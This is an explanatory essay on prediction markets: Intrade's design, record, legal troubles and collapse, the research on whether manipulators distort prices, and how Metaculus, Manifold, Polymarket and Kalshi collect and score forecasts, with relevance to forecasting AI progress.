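# Intrade and the case for prediction markets in AI forecasting

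## How Intrade turned bets into forecasts, and why it closed

Intrade was an online exchange in Dublin where members bet real money on events including elections, court cases, hurricanes and television talent shows. It was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so an onlooker can read the price as a probability. For about a decade it was the best-known prediction market, and American newspapers and television channels quoted its prices alongside the polls. It stopped trading in March 2013. By then economists, above all Robin Hanson of George Mason University, had used its record to argue that betting prices are good forecasts. Critics took its collapse as an argument against prediction markets in general, and the dispute continues. People who want to know when very capable artificial intelligence will arrive, or how much harm it might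 do, now consult sites that work on similar principles, and Intrade's history is part of the evidence on whether they should.

### The ten-dollar contract

Every Intrade contract settled at $10 if the event happened and $0 if it did not. Suppose that in 2012 one member bought ten contracts on Mitt Romney winning the presidency from another member, at $4.60 each. The buyer put up $46, the most the buyer could lose. The seller, who would owe $100 if Romney won, put up the other $54. Intrade froze both sums, so it had the full $100 before anyone voted. Romney lost, and the seller received the $100. Intrade took no side in the bet and could not lose money on the result as long as it kept the members' money safe.

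Intrade matched buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that were waiting to be accepted. A new order traded at once if it matched a waiting one and otherwise joined the list. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) used Intrade's own record of every trade in the 2012 presidential market, which covered about 287,000 transactions, 12.9 million contracts and 6,300 accounts. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell was only a penny or two per $10, so trading on an opinion was cheap.

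The rule that each side deposits its worst-case loss is stricter than the practice on ordinary futures exchanges, which collect deposits day by day as prices move. The economist Rajiv Sethi explained that the ordinary practice would fail here because a candidate can die or a government can fall overnight, moving the contract straight to $0 or $10. Intrade relaxed the rule when two bets offset each other. In Rothschild and Sethi's example, a trader who sold Obama at $6.00 had $4.00 frozen. If the trader later sold Romney at $3.50, Intrade released $3.50 of that, because only one of the two could win and the worst possible loss had shrunk to 50 cents.

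The argument for reading a price as a probability is based on profit. A trader who gives Romney a 53% chance values the contract at $5.30, so each purchase at $4.60 has an expected gain of 70 cents. If enough traders think so, they keep buying until the price reaches $5.30. A price that stays at $4.60 therefore implies a 46% chance, which is how the journalist Graeme Wood explained the prices in Pacific Standard's *Death at the Summit*. The argument assumes that traders have money, do not much mind risk, and follow the evidence. But 87% of those who traded the two main candidates in 2012 never switched sides, and the largest 1% of all accounts made 67% of the volume. The price balanced the money of two mostly entrenched camps. It might still be a good forecast, but the theory alone does not guarantee that.

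A prediction market also needs resolution, the decision, under a question's written rules, on whether the event happened and who gets the money. Elections are seldom hard to resolve. But when North Korea test-fired missiles in July 2006, TradeSports, Intrade's sister site, refused to pay the holders of a contract on that event because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it. Traders conceded that the decision followed the letter of the contract, but they had thought they were betting only on whether a launch would happen.

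### How good the prices were

Advocates could cite Intrade's impressive record in US elections. In 2004 George W. Bush's contracts traded above John Kerry's throughout the race, and the favourite on the eve of the vote won in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, as Rothschild noted in *Forecasting Elections* (2009). In the 2006 midterms, Intrade's bettors picked the winner of every race, according to Pacific Standard. In 2012 they picked the winner in 49 of 50 states, missing only Florida, according to Finance Magnates' *Bored With Forex, CFTC Targets Intrade on Illegal Commodity Trades*, though another tally counts Virginia as a second miss.

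The most famous case was a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be captured by the end of 2003. In early December it traded at about 40 cents, a 4% chance. The price began to move on 11 December, on unusual volume, two days before American soldiers found him and before the public heard anything. Presumably some traders had inside information. That would be a scandal in most markets, but several economists counted it in this market's favour, because a market meant to collect information should reward the people who have it. However, this is only one case, and among as many contracts as Intrade listed, a few will jump ahead of the news by luck. Its chief executive, John Delaney, told US regulators that it had listed 211,607 markets by mid-2008, in a letter that appears in Midas Oracle's *What InTrade CEO John Delaney told the CFTC about event markets*.

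Some of this record also belongs to TradeSports, Intrade's sister site. Sethi recalled that in August 2003 TradeSports was running and Intrade did not yet exist. His recollection suggests that the Saddam contract traded on TradeSports, though it is hard to reconcile with a later court filing by US regulators, which dates the intrade.com website to 2001 at the latest. The 2004 election results date from a period when one Irish company, Trade Exchange Network, owned both sites. Later writers, including Delaney, credited everything to Intrade.

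Counting correct favourites is a weak test because most states are never in doubt. A better test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of contracts that trade at $7, for example, should pay out. The economists Erik Snowberg, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz found that Intrade's prices were much less accurate above 90% and below 10%, where favourites were systematically priced too low and long shots too high.

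Rothschild gives the reason with an example. An investor who is 95% sure of a result sixty days ahead will pay only about 85 cents on the dollar, because the trade costs something and the money sits idle until the election. Some people also simply enjoy a long shot. Since the error is regular, a formula can undo much of it. The one Rothschild used is

probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the price is a fraction of the full payout. It pushes every price away from the middle. A price of 85% becomes about 96%, the 46% of the Romney example becomes about 43%, and a price of 10% becomes about 2%. The correction hardly matters for a close election, then, and matters a great deal for an unlikely event.

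Rothschild used the correction to address the most damaging objection to Intrade, that it did no better than polls. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien had argued that betting prices beat polls only when the polls are unadjusted. Early leads tend to shrink by election day, and they argued that polls adjusted for this predict better than the market. Rothschild compared forecasts for 74 state-level contests over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's website, which turned polls into probabilities, was slightly more accurate than Intrade's raw prices. Corrected Intrade prices, however, beat corrected polls, most clearly early in the campaign and in uncertain races. The 1.64 in the correction came from presidential betting between 1880 and 2004, so he had not fitted it to the 2008 results. But the comparison covered a single election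 year, in which the contests moved together, and he had to drop the District of Columbia and eleven Senate races because almost nobody was trading them.

Bettors may also have just been following the polls. Pacific Standard's *Intrade, We Hardly Knew Ye* gives the example of Newt Gingrich, whose price in the 2012 Republican contest rose and fell twice with his poll numbers, although he had hardly any endorsements and, in the writer's view, virtually no chance. The same writer had made small profits by buying Hillary Clinton contracts before the 2008 Ohio primary and selling them the next day, without ever believing she would be the nominee. Trades like that push the price towards what other people will pay the next day. In the last months of the 2012 campaign, Obama's contract was also 5 to 10 percentage points lower on Intrade than on Betfair, a larger British exchange, so at least one of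 the prices was substantially wrong. A single large trader on Intrade probably caused much of the gap, and people had also tried to move the price in 2004 and 2008.

On elections, Intrade was about as accurate as the best free alternative, and somewhat more accurate after a correction that its website did not apply. That result is respectable but smaller than its admirers claimed. A market should be most useful where there are no polls to copy, but the usual evidence on such questions was anecdotes like the Saddam contract.

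### What advocates built on the record

Hanson proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters and their representatives would choose the goal, such as raising some measure of national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies. Each proposal would have two markets, one on welfare if the proposal passes and one on welfare if it fails. Bets would be void in the market whose condition wasn't met. If the price in the first market were clearly higher, the proposal would become law. This requires the difference between the two conditional prices to be right years in advance, and a good price on who will carry Ohio is weak evidence that it would be.

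The mainstream of the profession asked for something much more modest. *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008), a statement in *Science* with 22 signatories, including Hanson, asked for relief from American gambling and futures law. It proposed that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of futures, options and event contracts, create a safe harbour for small-stakes markets, with deposits capped at perhaps $2,000 per person per year. Universities, other non-profit research bodies and government agencies could run these markets, and firms could run them for their own staff. Congress would override conflicting state and federal gambling laws. The model was the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by professors that the CFTC had agreed in 1992 to leave alone. The statement's main evidence was that, in the final week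 of four presidential campaigns, Iowa prices missed the vote shares by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup poll. In *Lobbying for Prediction Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that signing meant only that he thought the change better than the status quo.

Delaney pointed out in his July 2008 letter that this proposal did nothing for a commercial exchange open to the public. Intrade had given academics its data, usually for free, and had listed markets at their request. The academics described the benefits of such markets without distinguishing between Iowa and Intrade, and Delaney in effect asked why they did distinguish between them when asking for legal protection. He suspected that they had settled for what seemed politically achievable, and he urged the CFTC to apply common standards to everyone.

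In his own comment to the CFTC, which appears in Midas Oracle's *How InTrade CEO John Delaney tried to undo the great damage done*, Hanson called it "mostly wishful thinking" to expect non-profit hosts to behave better than businesses. Less than two months earlier, he had signed a statement that relied on the distinction between the two. He proposed instead allowing any market whose sponsor pays enough that traders do not lose on average, since nobody would pay for that without wanting the information. He also argued for light rules, because he had heard that approval for a futures market cost something like a million dollars, while much of the value of prediction markets might lie in a great many questions worth a thousand dollars each. He told critics of his caution that the CFTC had asked for help in a difficult political situation, and that if he were king he would legalise gambling altogether.

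### The law

The first of two setbacks for Intrade was legal. In May 2005 Delaney asked the CFTC to regulate the exchange. Instead, in September, the agency issued an order against Trade Exchange Network for offering Americans contracts on crude oil, gold, exchange rates and Federal Reserve decisions. The order was not based on its election contracts. The CFTC held that the contracts it cited were options and that only exchanges it supervised could sell them to the public. The company agreed to stop, paid $150,000 and promised to show a pop-up notice to any American who tried to trade a forbidden contract. The following year Congress attached the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act to a port security bill. The act barred American financial institutions from dealing with online gambling businesses. It remained unclear whether Intrade was one, but Delaney stopped travelling to the United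 States for fear of arrest.

The CFTC sued Intrade on 26 November 2012. The CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) gives examples of the contracts at issue: whether gold would close above a certain price, whether the euro would stay above a dollar, whether 75 American banks would fail in 2011, and whether the United States would attack North Korea. The agency also alleged that Intrade took orders from anyone, despite certifying in two annual filings that it dealt only with "eligible" participants. For an individual, that meant assets of more than $10 million, or $5 million for someone hedging a risk. The complaint named no election contracts, though the CFTC had already turned down an application from another exchange, Nadex, to list political contracts. The suit still ended Intrade's election markets. Intrade shut out all its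 American customers and lost 75% of its remaining accounts as a result, according to Ron Bernstein, a founder who had come back to help run the company.

In 2015 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled against Intrade. *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction* (Powell, 2015) reports that he rejected the companies' narrow definition of an option and held that the CFTC had authority over yes-or-no contracts, including those on weather and economic statistics. The court found that Americans had been able to trade 5,503 prohibited contracts between September 2007 and June 2012. The company had no block in place for American customers on 2,027 of them, and it had lifted the blocks on others. The CFTC dropped the charge of false filings. In 2018, five years after the exchange closed, the penalty was set at $3 million, in addition to almost $250,000 that the companies had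 returned to US customers (CFTC, *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay*, 2018).

### The missing money

Intrade closed because of a shortfall in its accounts. On 10 March 2013 it stopped trading, settled every open contract at its current value and froze all withdrawals, citing possible "financial irregularities". *A Prediction Market Mystery* (Sethi, 2013) notes that Intrade had told customers it kept their deposits in bank accounts separate from company funds. If that had been true, no bet could have left Intrade short of money, however surprising the outcome.

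Intrade was $700,000 short. An audit had found "insufficient documentation" for $2.6 million transferred from the business to accounts held by Delaney, its chief executive, who had died in May 2011 about 50 yards from the summit of Everest. Intrade said it would try to recover $3.5 million from two parties, one of them reportedly Delaney's estate. The company avoided immediate liquidation because customers agreed not to demand their full balances at once, but the exchange never reopened. Bernstein blamed Delaney's sudden death and the incomplete records he left, and insisted that the trouble had nothing to do with running a prediction market.

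He had a point, since any business that holds other people's money can lose it this way. The payments to Delaney dated from 2010 and 2011, before the CFTC sued, so the suit did not cause the shortfall. But it may have exposed the shortfall by requiring Intrade to pay out its American customers by the end of 2012.

### What people concluded

Most economists who wrote about the CFTC's lawsuit sided with Intrade. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued on Econlib (2012) that customers trusted the site because of its reputation, and that in the internet age they needed no other protection. Sethi thought the agency should focus on real threats to financial stability. He took one argument for regulation seriously, that deposits in Ireland might not be safe, but he was thinking of Irish banks failing. Four months later he conceded that he had been too optimistic and concluded that reputation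 alone is "simply not enough".

Caplan's argument fails because customers can judge from experience whether an exchange pays winners promptly, but they can't tell whether their deposits are still in the bank until too many people ask for them at once. By April 2013 some of the press had declared the regulators vindicated, and the regulators had been right about the need for supervision. But the CFTC had sued Intrade over unlicensed options and had not accused it of mishandling deposits. Before the suit, Delaney had twice asked for the kind of oversight that might have caught the problem. A licence doesn't guarantee that deposits are safe, either. MF Global, a broker the CFTC supervised, had lost customers' money in 2011.

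Wood suggested, more bleakly, that prediction markets may have failed to spread because people don't want accurate forecasts. He argued that we follow pundits and hold opinions mainly to show which group we belong to, and a neutral number doesn't help us do that. Intrade never grew much beyond gamblers and hobbyists. But Wood's claim is too strong, since FiveThirtyEight also offered neutral numbers and drew five million page views on election day in 2008. Americans who wanted probabilities could get them there for free, while banks were under orders to block payments to Intrade.

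Hanson, whom Wood had interviewed, mostly agreed. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Graeme Wood on Futarchy*, he placed his hopes in markets inside companies and compared them with cost accounting. A manager who proposes cost accounting when no firm does it seems to be accusing colleagues of theft, but once every firm does it, a manager who wants to do without it looks like the thief. Betting on whether a project will meet its deadline could become normal in the same way, and governments would then find it easier to accept. The comparison explains why the practice would last once it was common, but not why the first firms would put up with the embarrassment of adopting it.

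## Whether manipulators spoil the price

One objection to having governments or companies act on betting prices is that people may trade in order to change them. Price manipulation here means trading at an expected loss to change what other people infer from the price. Tampering with the event itself is a separate problem. In 2003 the economist Joseph Stiglitz criticized the Policy Analysis Market, a planned futures market on events in the Middle East, in the Los Angeles Times. He warned that manipulation in a market with few participants could create a false sense of security or a false alarm. Hanson replied that manipulators should make prices more accurate.

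### Why a manipulator might help

A manipulator who sells a contract for less than it is worth offers a profit to anyone who knows better. Traders who expect manipulators therefore have a reason to bet more and to research the contract's value more carefully. Their bets push the price back, and because they are better informed, the price should be more accurate, on average, than in a market where nobody expected manipulation.

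Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added a manipulator to a market model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Kyle's model has informed traders, "noise traders" whose orders have nothing to do with the contract's value, and market makers, who see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total. The manipulator has a target price and suffers a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target. The other traders do not know the target. Hanson and Oprea found that the average target the others expect has no effect on prices, but more uncertainty about the target (a higher variance) can make prices more accurate.

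The simplest version of Kyle's own model, with one informed trader, shows why. The market makers set

price = prior estimate + λ × (net orders − expected net orders), with λ = s / 2n,

where s is the standard deviation of the contract's value before trading and n is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders, including any manipulator's. If everyone expects a campaign to push its candidate up by a certain amount, the market makers subtract that amount inside the bracket and it drops out. Now suppose that uncertainty about a manipulator doubles n. Each order then moves the price half as much, and the informed trader responds by trading twice as much, which leaves the price exactly as accurate as before. But the informed trader's expected profit, which is sn / 2, has doubled, so it is worth paying for better information. The whole gain in accuracy comes from that last step. If there is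 nothing more to find out, or if finding out costs too much, the manipulator does no good even in theory.

Hanson's post *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, answered the blogger Matt Yglesias, who had argued that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if that undercut support for clean energy laws. Hanson conceded that after the fact, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, a manipulator who buys does raise the price. His claim was about the average effect, judged beforehand, across everything a manipulator might want and everything the other traders might know. One reader asked how an insider could ever move the price if traders can't tell insiders from manipulators. In Kyle's model both move it by the same amount per contract, so a particular manipulator can succeed on a particular day, and someone who consults only that day's price may be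 misled. Hanson claimed only "a reasonable presumption" in favour of trying such markets, since the theory rests on assumptions.

Some of those assumptions are demanding. Kyle's market makers know how much uninformed trading to expect, never run out of money and are always present. In a real market, the other traders have to suspect manipulation, have the capital to bet against it, and get it to the exchange in time. If they underestimate n, they will set λ too high and mistake the manipulator's orders for informed trading.

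### The early tests

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. Each subject had a partial clue to the value of the asset they were trading, and in some sessions half of the traders also earned more if the price was higher. Prices were no less accurate in those sessions. The other traders compensated for the biased offers by changing the price at which they would accept a trade. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added outsiders who knew only the market price and had to forecast the asset's value from it. Some traders had a stake in what the outsiders believed, and they tried to manipulate the price. Hanson counts both experiments as confirmation of the theory.

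Porter also co-wrote the paper whose laboratory results are hardest to reconcile with that theory, *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010). It found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could destroy the market's ability to collect information and mislead people who relied on its prices. Offers that no one had yet accepted remained informative, because the manipulators mostly influenced completed trades. The laboratory evidence is therefore divided, and the manipulator's budget seems to matter a great deal.

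In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf used trading records from TradeSports, Intrade's sister site, to study two sudden falls in the price of George W. Bush's re-election. On 13 September 2004 it dropped 13 points in fourteen minutes. On 15 October it fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes, and TradeSports confirmed that one investor's trades were responsible. The October price was statistically back to normal about three minutes after the selling stopped, and the September price after about 45 minutes. The October attack used about $20,000, and the seller would have lost more than a tenth of that if they had bought the contracts back at once. But the attack got into the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000, so it was a cheap way to get publicity if the seller wanted that.

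Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers accused them of rigging the odds. They found 46 accusations, including alleged bluffs and sham bets between friends. In presidential races, the odds generally returned to about their earlier level within days. When they added state and city races, however, prices that Democrats had supposedly pushed up were still somewhat high five days later. This is weak evidence either way, because an accusation does not prove manipulation and nobody knows how the odds would have moved without it.

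An experiment avoids that problem. During the 2000 campaign one of the two made eleven trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to favour. The trades totalled $3,116, or about 2% of all trading. They raised the price of the chosen contracts by about 4% on average within half an hour. Half of that increase disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

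Iowa had two linked contracts, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the vote shares. When the experimenter traded only one, the price of the other barely moved, so other traders apparently did not think there was any news. When he traded both, as someone with inside information would, the effect lasted about a day. Trades late in the campaign also took about a day to wear off, even though the market had grown by then. Rhode and Strumpf concluded that manipulating these markets for more than a short time is difficult and expensive, though their results suggest that it is less difficult for someone who imitates an insider well.

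### The wall at 70

The 2012 presidential market on Intrade is a harder case for Hanson. Rothschild and Sethi found that one account, which they call Trader B, consistently bought Romney contracts and sold Obama contracts, supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks, and lost $6.88 million.

On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade's order book contained offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at prices between 70 and 71, on a scale of 0 to 100, and bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30. Leaving such orders open as results come in is normally foolish, because better-informed traders can accept them before the price adjusts. Obama's price rose with the news on Betfair but stayed near 70 on Intrade for hours. Starting at 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, Trader B spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold it there. At about 9:00, as voting ended in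 Colorado, the trader withdrew, and Obama's Intrade price jumped to the Betfair level. Trader B returned an hour later to support Romney at a much lower price, and the gap reopened.

Suppose Obama's true chance was 82%, about what prices on the other large exchanges implied before the vote. Someone who sold a contract at 70 received $7.00 for something worth $8.20 on average, an expected loss of $1.20 per contract, or $120,000 on 100,000 contracts. Intrade also required each side to deposit its worst-case loss, which was $3.00 per contract for the seller and $7.00 for the buyer. With $300,000 for deposits on 100,000 contracts, a manipulator could hold the price down until other people had brought $700,000 to the exchange to buy them. Those buyers could expect a 17% return within days, which ought to have attracted plenty of them.

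*Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* (2012), a post on Overcoming Bias, explains what kept traders out. Americans could not pay into Intrade by card, and a bank transfer took at least two days and cost over $20. People elsewhere could use cards, but only up to $2,000 in the first month and $5,000 after that. Opening an account took another day or two. The post's author and some colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, bet on Obama on Intrade and on Romney elsewhere. They made about $500 each, but their bets were far too small to move the price.

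Slow transfers explain the last few days better than the three weeks before, when the gap was already 5 to 10 points and there was time to wire money, as the post's author acknowledged. The gap may have lasted partly because betting on both exchanges was costly. Neither exchange took account of a bet on the other, so a trader had to deposit the worst-case loss on both bets. Betfair also took 2 to 5% of winnings, and its contracts were in pounds. The problem was probably not new. According to the same post, Intrade's price had also diverged in John McCain's favour in 2008, though by less.

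Trader B's motive is uncertain. Someone who simply thought Romney would win could have bought the same contract more cheaply on Betfair, and would have had little reason to place a large block of orders and remove it as the last swing state finished voting. Rothschild and Sethi also considered whether the trader was insuring against losses in the stock market. Share prices had risen with Bush's chances in 2004, so an investor betting on a fall in shares might have backed the Republican as insurance. But when Obama's price fell from 71 to about 65 during the first debate of 2012, stock futures slipped slightly instead of rising. This also makes it unlikely that anyone could have profited in the stock market by pushing up Romney's price. A political motive fits better. Seven million dollars was little compared with the $2.6 billion cost of the presidential campaigns, and making the race look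 closer might have kept donors and volunteers from giving up.

Manipulation is the better explanation for the wall of orders, but there are reasons to doubt it. Betfair was awkward for Americans to use, so a stubborn believer in Romney might well have stayed on Intrade. It is also odd that no rich Obama supporter tried to move the price, if doing so was so cheap and useful. The motive made no difference to the accuracy of the price.

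Rothschild and Sethi doubt that many people were fooled. Anyone could see that Intrade's prices were out of line with those on other exchanges, and people were posting screenshots of its order book that afternoon. Averages across several exchanges, corrected for the usual underpricing of favourites, were especially accurate that year. Traders did suspect manipulation, as Hanson's argument requires, but they didn't have enough money on Intrade to correct the price. The episode also makes Deck and colleagues' finding about waiting offers less reassuring, because Trader B used waiting offers to hold the price.

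### Small pushes that lasted

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment, after taking comments on the design from Hanson and Strumpf, among others. They used Manifold, where users trade in Mana, a play currency that at the time could be turned into charitable donations at 100 Mana to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 markets, on subjects including the American election, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and AI progress. For each market, they chose at random whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone.

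This opened a ten-point gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap would have closed if other traders had corrected the pushes, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In markets with an above-median number of traders, traders undid 33% of the push in the first week, compared with 17% in the rest. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts without betting, they undid 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically firm.

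The authors' own model suggests why the correction stopped short. Their simulated traders dislike risk and have limited money, so each bets only a little against a price that looks wrong. With eleven such traders whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a push from 50 to 55 was only about 40% undone once the price had settled. Traders may also learn from the price itself. If a trader's new belief is

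λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief,

where λ now stands for the weight the trader gives to the price, then a higher λ makes the push more persistent. At λ = 1 nobody pushes back at all, since everyone takes the new price to be correct. This would explain the difference that Metaculus seemed to make, because a forecast from elsewhere gives traders something other than the price to go by.

These results undercut the claim that manipulation wears off within hours, at least for small markets. But the markets were very small, with 27 traders on average, and the authors left out any that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or two dollars, to move by five points. Few people will research a question for a share of two dollars. In a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, the authors spent about $16 per trade and moved prices by four points. They again found effects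 on every day they measured, up to the sixth. Prices may have recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The experiment also doesn't test Hanson's central claim. He compares the average accuracy of markets in which people expect manipulation with that of markets in which they don't, while Rasooly and Rozzi measured how long an unexpected manipulation affects the price. They did show that a price can stay wrong for two months when correcting it isn't worth anyone's time. They excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but they acknowledged that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Many questions about the future of AI would require such long-running markets.

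### Traders with very deep pockets

Much of the older evidence for prediction markets comes from exchanges that capped what one person could bet. Several of the newer ones accept bets in the millions. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest who never changes its opinion. They derived a simple rule for where the price settles when the ordinary traders are right on average:

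error in the price = whale's share of all the money × error in the whale's opinion.

In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of the money to distort the price appreciably, but this figure should not be taken as a general safety margin. This whale was wrong by only 10 points, so by the rule a 40% share moves the price by 4 points. A whale who acted as if the true chance were 40 points higher than it is would need only 10% of the money for the same effect, and a manipulator can act on any opinion. Moderate herding, in which traders move their own estimates towards the market price, hardly slowed the recovery from a distortion, but very strong herding prolonged the recovery and made the price swing back and forth. The paper recommends considering limits on the size of bets in election markets.

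Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, make a similar recommendation using a different model, in which the manipulator wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about losses. The manipulator's best strategy is to behave like a trader who has received very good news, so they propose limiting how far the price can move at a time. Such a limit would presumably also slow traders who really have good news.

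The 2024 presidential election showed how hard it can be to tell a manipulator from an informed trader. Weeks before the vote, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, an exchange that uses cryptocurrency, and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. To an onlooker this looked much like 2012, with one very rich trader backing the Republican. Trump won and the bets paid off, but that does not prove the trader knew something, since Trump was never a long shot. Still, a rule that kept out everyone who looked like Trader B would have kept out this trader too, along with any information the bets contained.

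People who use the price have the same difficulty. Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend* agrees with Hanson and Oprea about the long run, but concedes that possible manipulation puts "an implied asterisk" next to every price. In the laboratory study *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found that suspicion of manipulation led decision-makers to make too little use of the price, even when nobody was manipulating it. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, which relies on suspicion of manipulation to draw in traders who correct the price, because the people the price is meant to inform may share that suspicion and ignore it.

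## How Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are built

Intrade wrote the questions, held the money, matched the bets and decided who had won. Its best-known successors handle these jobs differently. They are forecasting platforms, which are sites that collect and combine probability forecasts, with or without money at stake. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, asks members for probabilities and scores their forecasts. Manifold, founded in 2021, runs prediction markets in play money. Polymarket, founded in 2020, takes cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, which opened in 2021, takes dollars.

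| | Metaculus | Manifold | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Reputation, and prizes in some tournaments | Mana, a play currency | Dollar-pegged cryptocurrency; dollars on its US exchange | Dollars |
| Holder of the stakes | Nobody, since members deposit nothing | The company | A program on a public blockchain; a clearing house in the US | A clearing house under CFTC supervision |
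| Source of the probability | Median of forecasts, weighted towards recent ones | Automated market maker | Order book | Order book |
| Author of the questions | Members propose, staff and moderators approve | Any user | The company | The company |
| Judge of the resolution | Staff and moderators | The question's author, whom moderators can overrule | A vote of token holders if there is a dispute; the exchange itself in the US | The exchange |
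| US legal status, December 2026 | Takes no bets | Takes no cash bets | Licensed; reportedly under federal investigation | Licensed; fighting several states in court |

### Forecasts without a market

Metaculus has no traders and therefore no price. It keeps each member's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to

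e^√n.

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes the weighted median of the forecasts, the point with half the total weight on each side. Recent forecasts get more weight. With 100 forecasters, the 50 most recent forecasts have about 96% of the weight, so old forecasts from people who have lost interest have little effect.

Members compete for points. In the basic version of the score, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened receives

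100 × (1 + log₂ p),

averaged over the time the question was open. A forecast of 50% earns nothing. A forecast of 70% earns 49 points if the event happens and costs 74 if it doesn't. Someone who really believes 70% has a higher expected score from saying so than from giving any other number.

Metaculus members forecast for points rather than money, so they have no deposits for a dishonest operator to lose. Favourites on Intrade traded below their true chances partly because traders' money sat idle, and Metaculus avoids this too. Members also can't buy influence, so Trader B, who lost almost $7 million betting on Romney in 2012, would have had one forecast among many. But a member with excellent information also has only one forecast and can't bet more to show confidence. Points are probably also a weaker reason than money to research a dull question, and a determined manipulator could open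 fake accounts.

### Hanson's market maker and Manifold's

An order book is of little use when nobody is there to trade. Rothschild had to drop eleven Senate races from his study of Intrade for that reason. In the early 2000s Hanson devised a remedy, an automated market maker, which is a formula that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. His version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, keeps count of q_i, the number of contracts it has sold on each outcome i. Each contract pays 1 if its outcome occurs. The formula is

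C = b ln(Σ exp(q_i / b)),

where the operator chooses the constant b. Each trader pays the amount by which the trade raises C. The price of outcome i, which doubles as its probability, is exp(q_i / b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the outcomes.

If b = 100 and no contracts have been sold on either of two outcomes, C is 100 ln 2, or about 69, and both prices are 50%. A trader who wants to raise Yes to 70% must buy about 85 Yes contracts. This raises C to about 120 and costs the trader the difference, about 51. If the event happens, the contracts pay 85 and the trader gains 34. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 51. A trader who believes the probability is 70% has an expected gain of about 8, and buying fewer or more contracts would lower it. The gain of 34 and the loss of 51 are in the same proportion as Metaculus's 49 and 74 points because both systems use a logarithmic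 score.

The operator can lose at most about 69, whichever outcome occurs, because it has collected C minus the initial 69, and C is always at least as large as the number of contracts sold on any one outcome. The operator's loss is a subsidy that pays traders for information, much like the sponsored markets Hanson recommended to the CFTC. With b = 1,000, moving the price would cost ten times as much, and the operator could lose up to 693.

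Manifold's formula starts from a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares, and every trade must leave

y^p × n^(1−p)

unchanged, where p is a constant that allows a market to open at any probability. If p is one half, the product of y and n stays the same and the probability of Yes is n / (y + n). Suppose the pool holds 100 of each. A user who bets 53 Mana on Yes adds 53 shares of each kind and takes out Yes shares until the product is 10,000 again. The user leaves with about 88 Yes shares, and the pool has about 65 Yes and 153 No, which gives a probability of 70%.

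Near 50%, then, moving the price costs about the same under Manifold's formula as under Hanson's, but the costs differ near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 99% takes about 695 Mana in this pool and 230 under Hanson's rule with b = 100. The higher cost makes it harder for someone to make an event look certain, but it also discourages honest corrections. A trader who knew the event would happen would tie up 695 Mana to win 23, so long shots can stay too expensive, as they did on Intrade.

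Because the formula supplies the other side of every bet, anyone can open a market on anything. Manifold is the only betting platform that allows this, according to an essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. This makes it easy to ask the many small questions that Hanson hoped for. But traders can easily move the price in a small market, as Rasooly and Rozzi showed on Manifold.

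### Order books and other people's money

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, as Intrade did. Their contracts pay $1, and people usually read the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as the probability. In 2024 Kalshi began paying interest on money tied up in open bets, which weakens one reason favourites trade too low.

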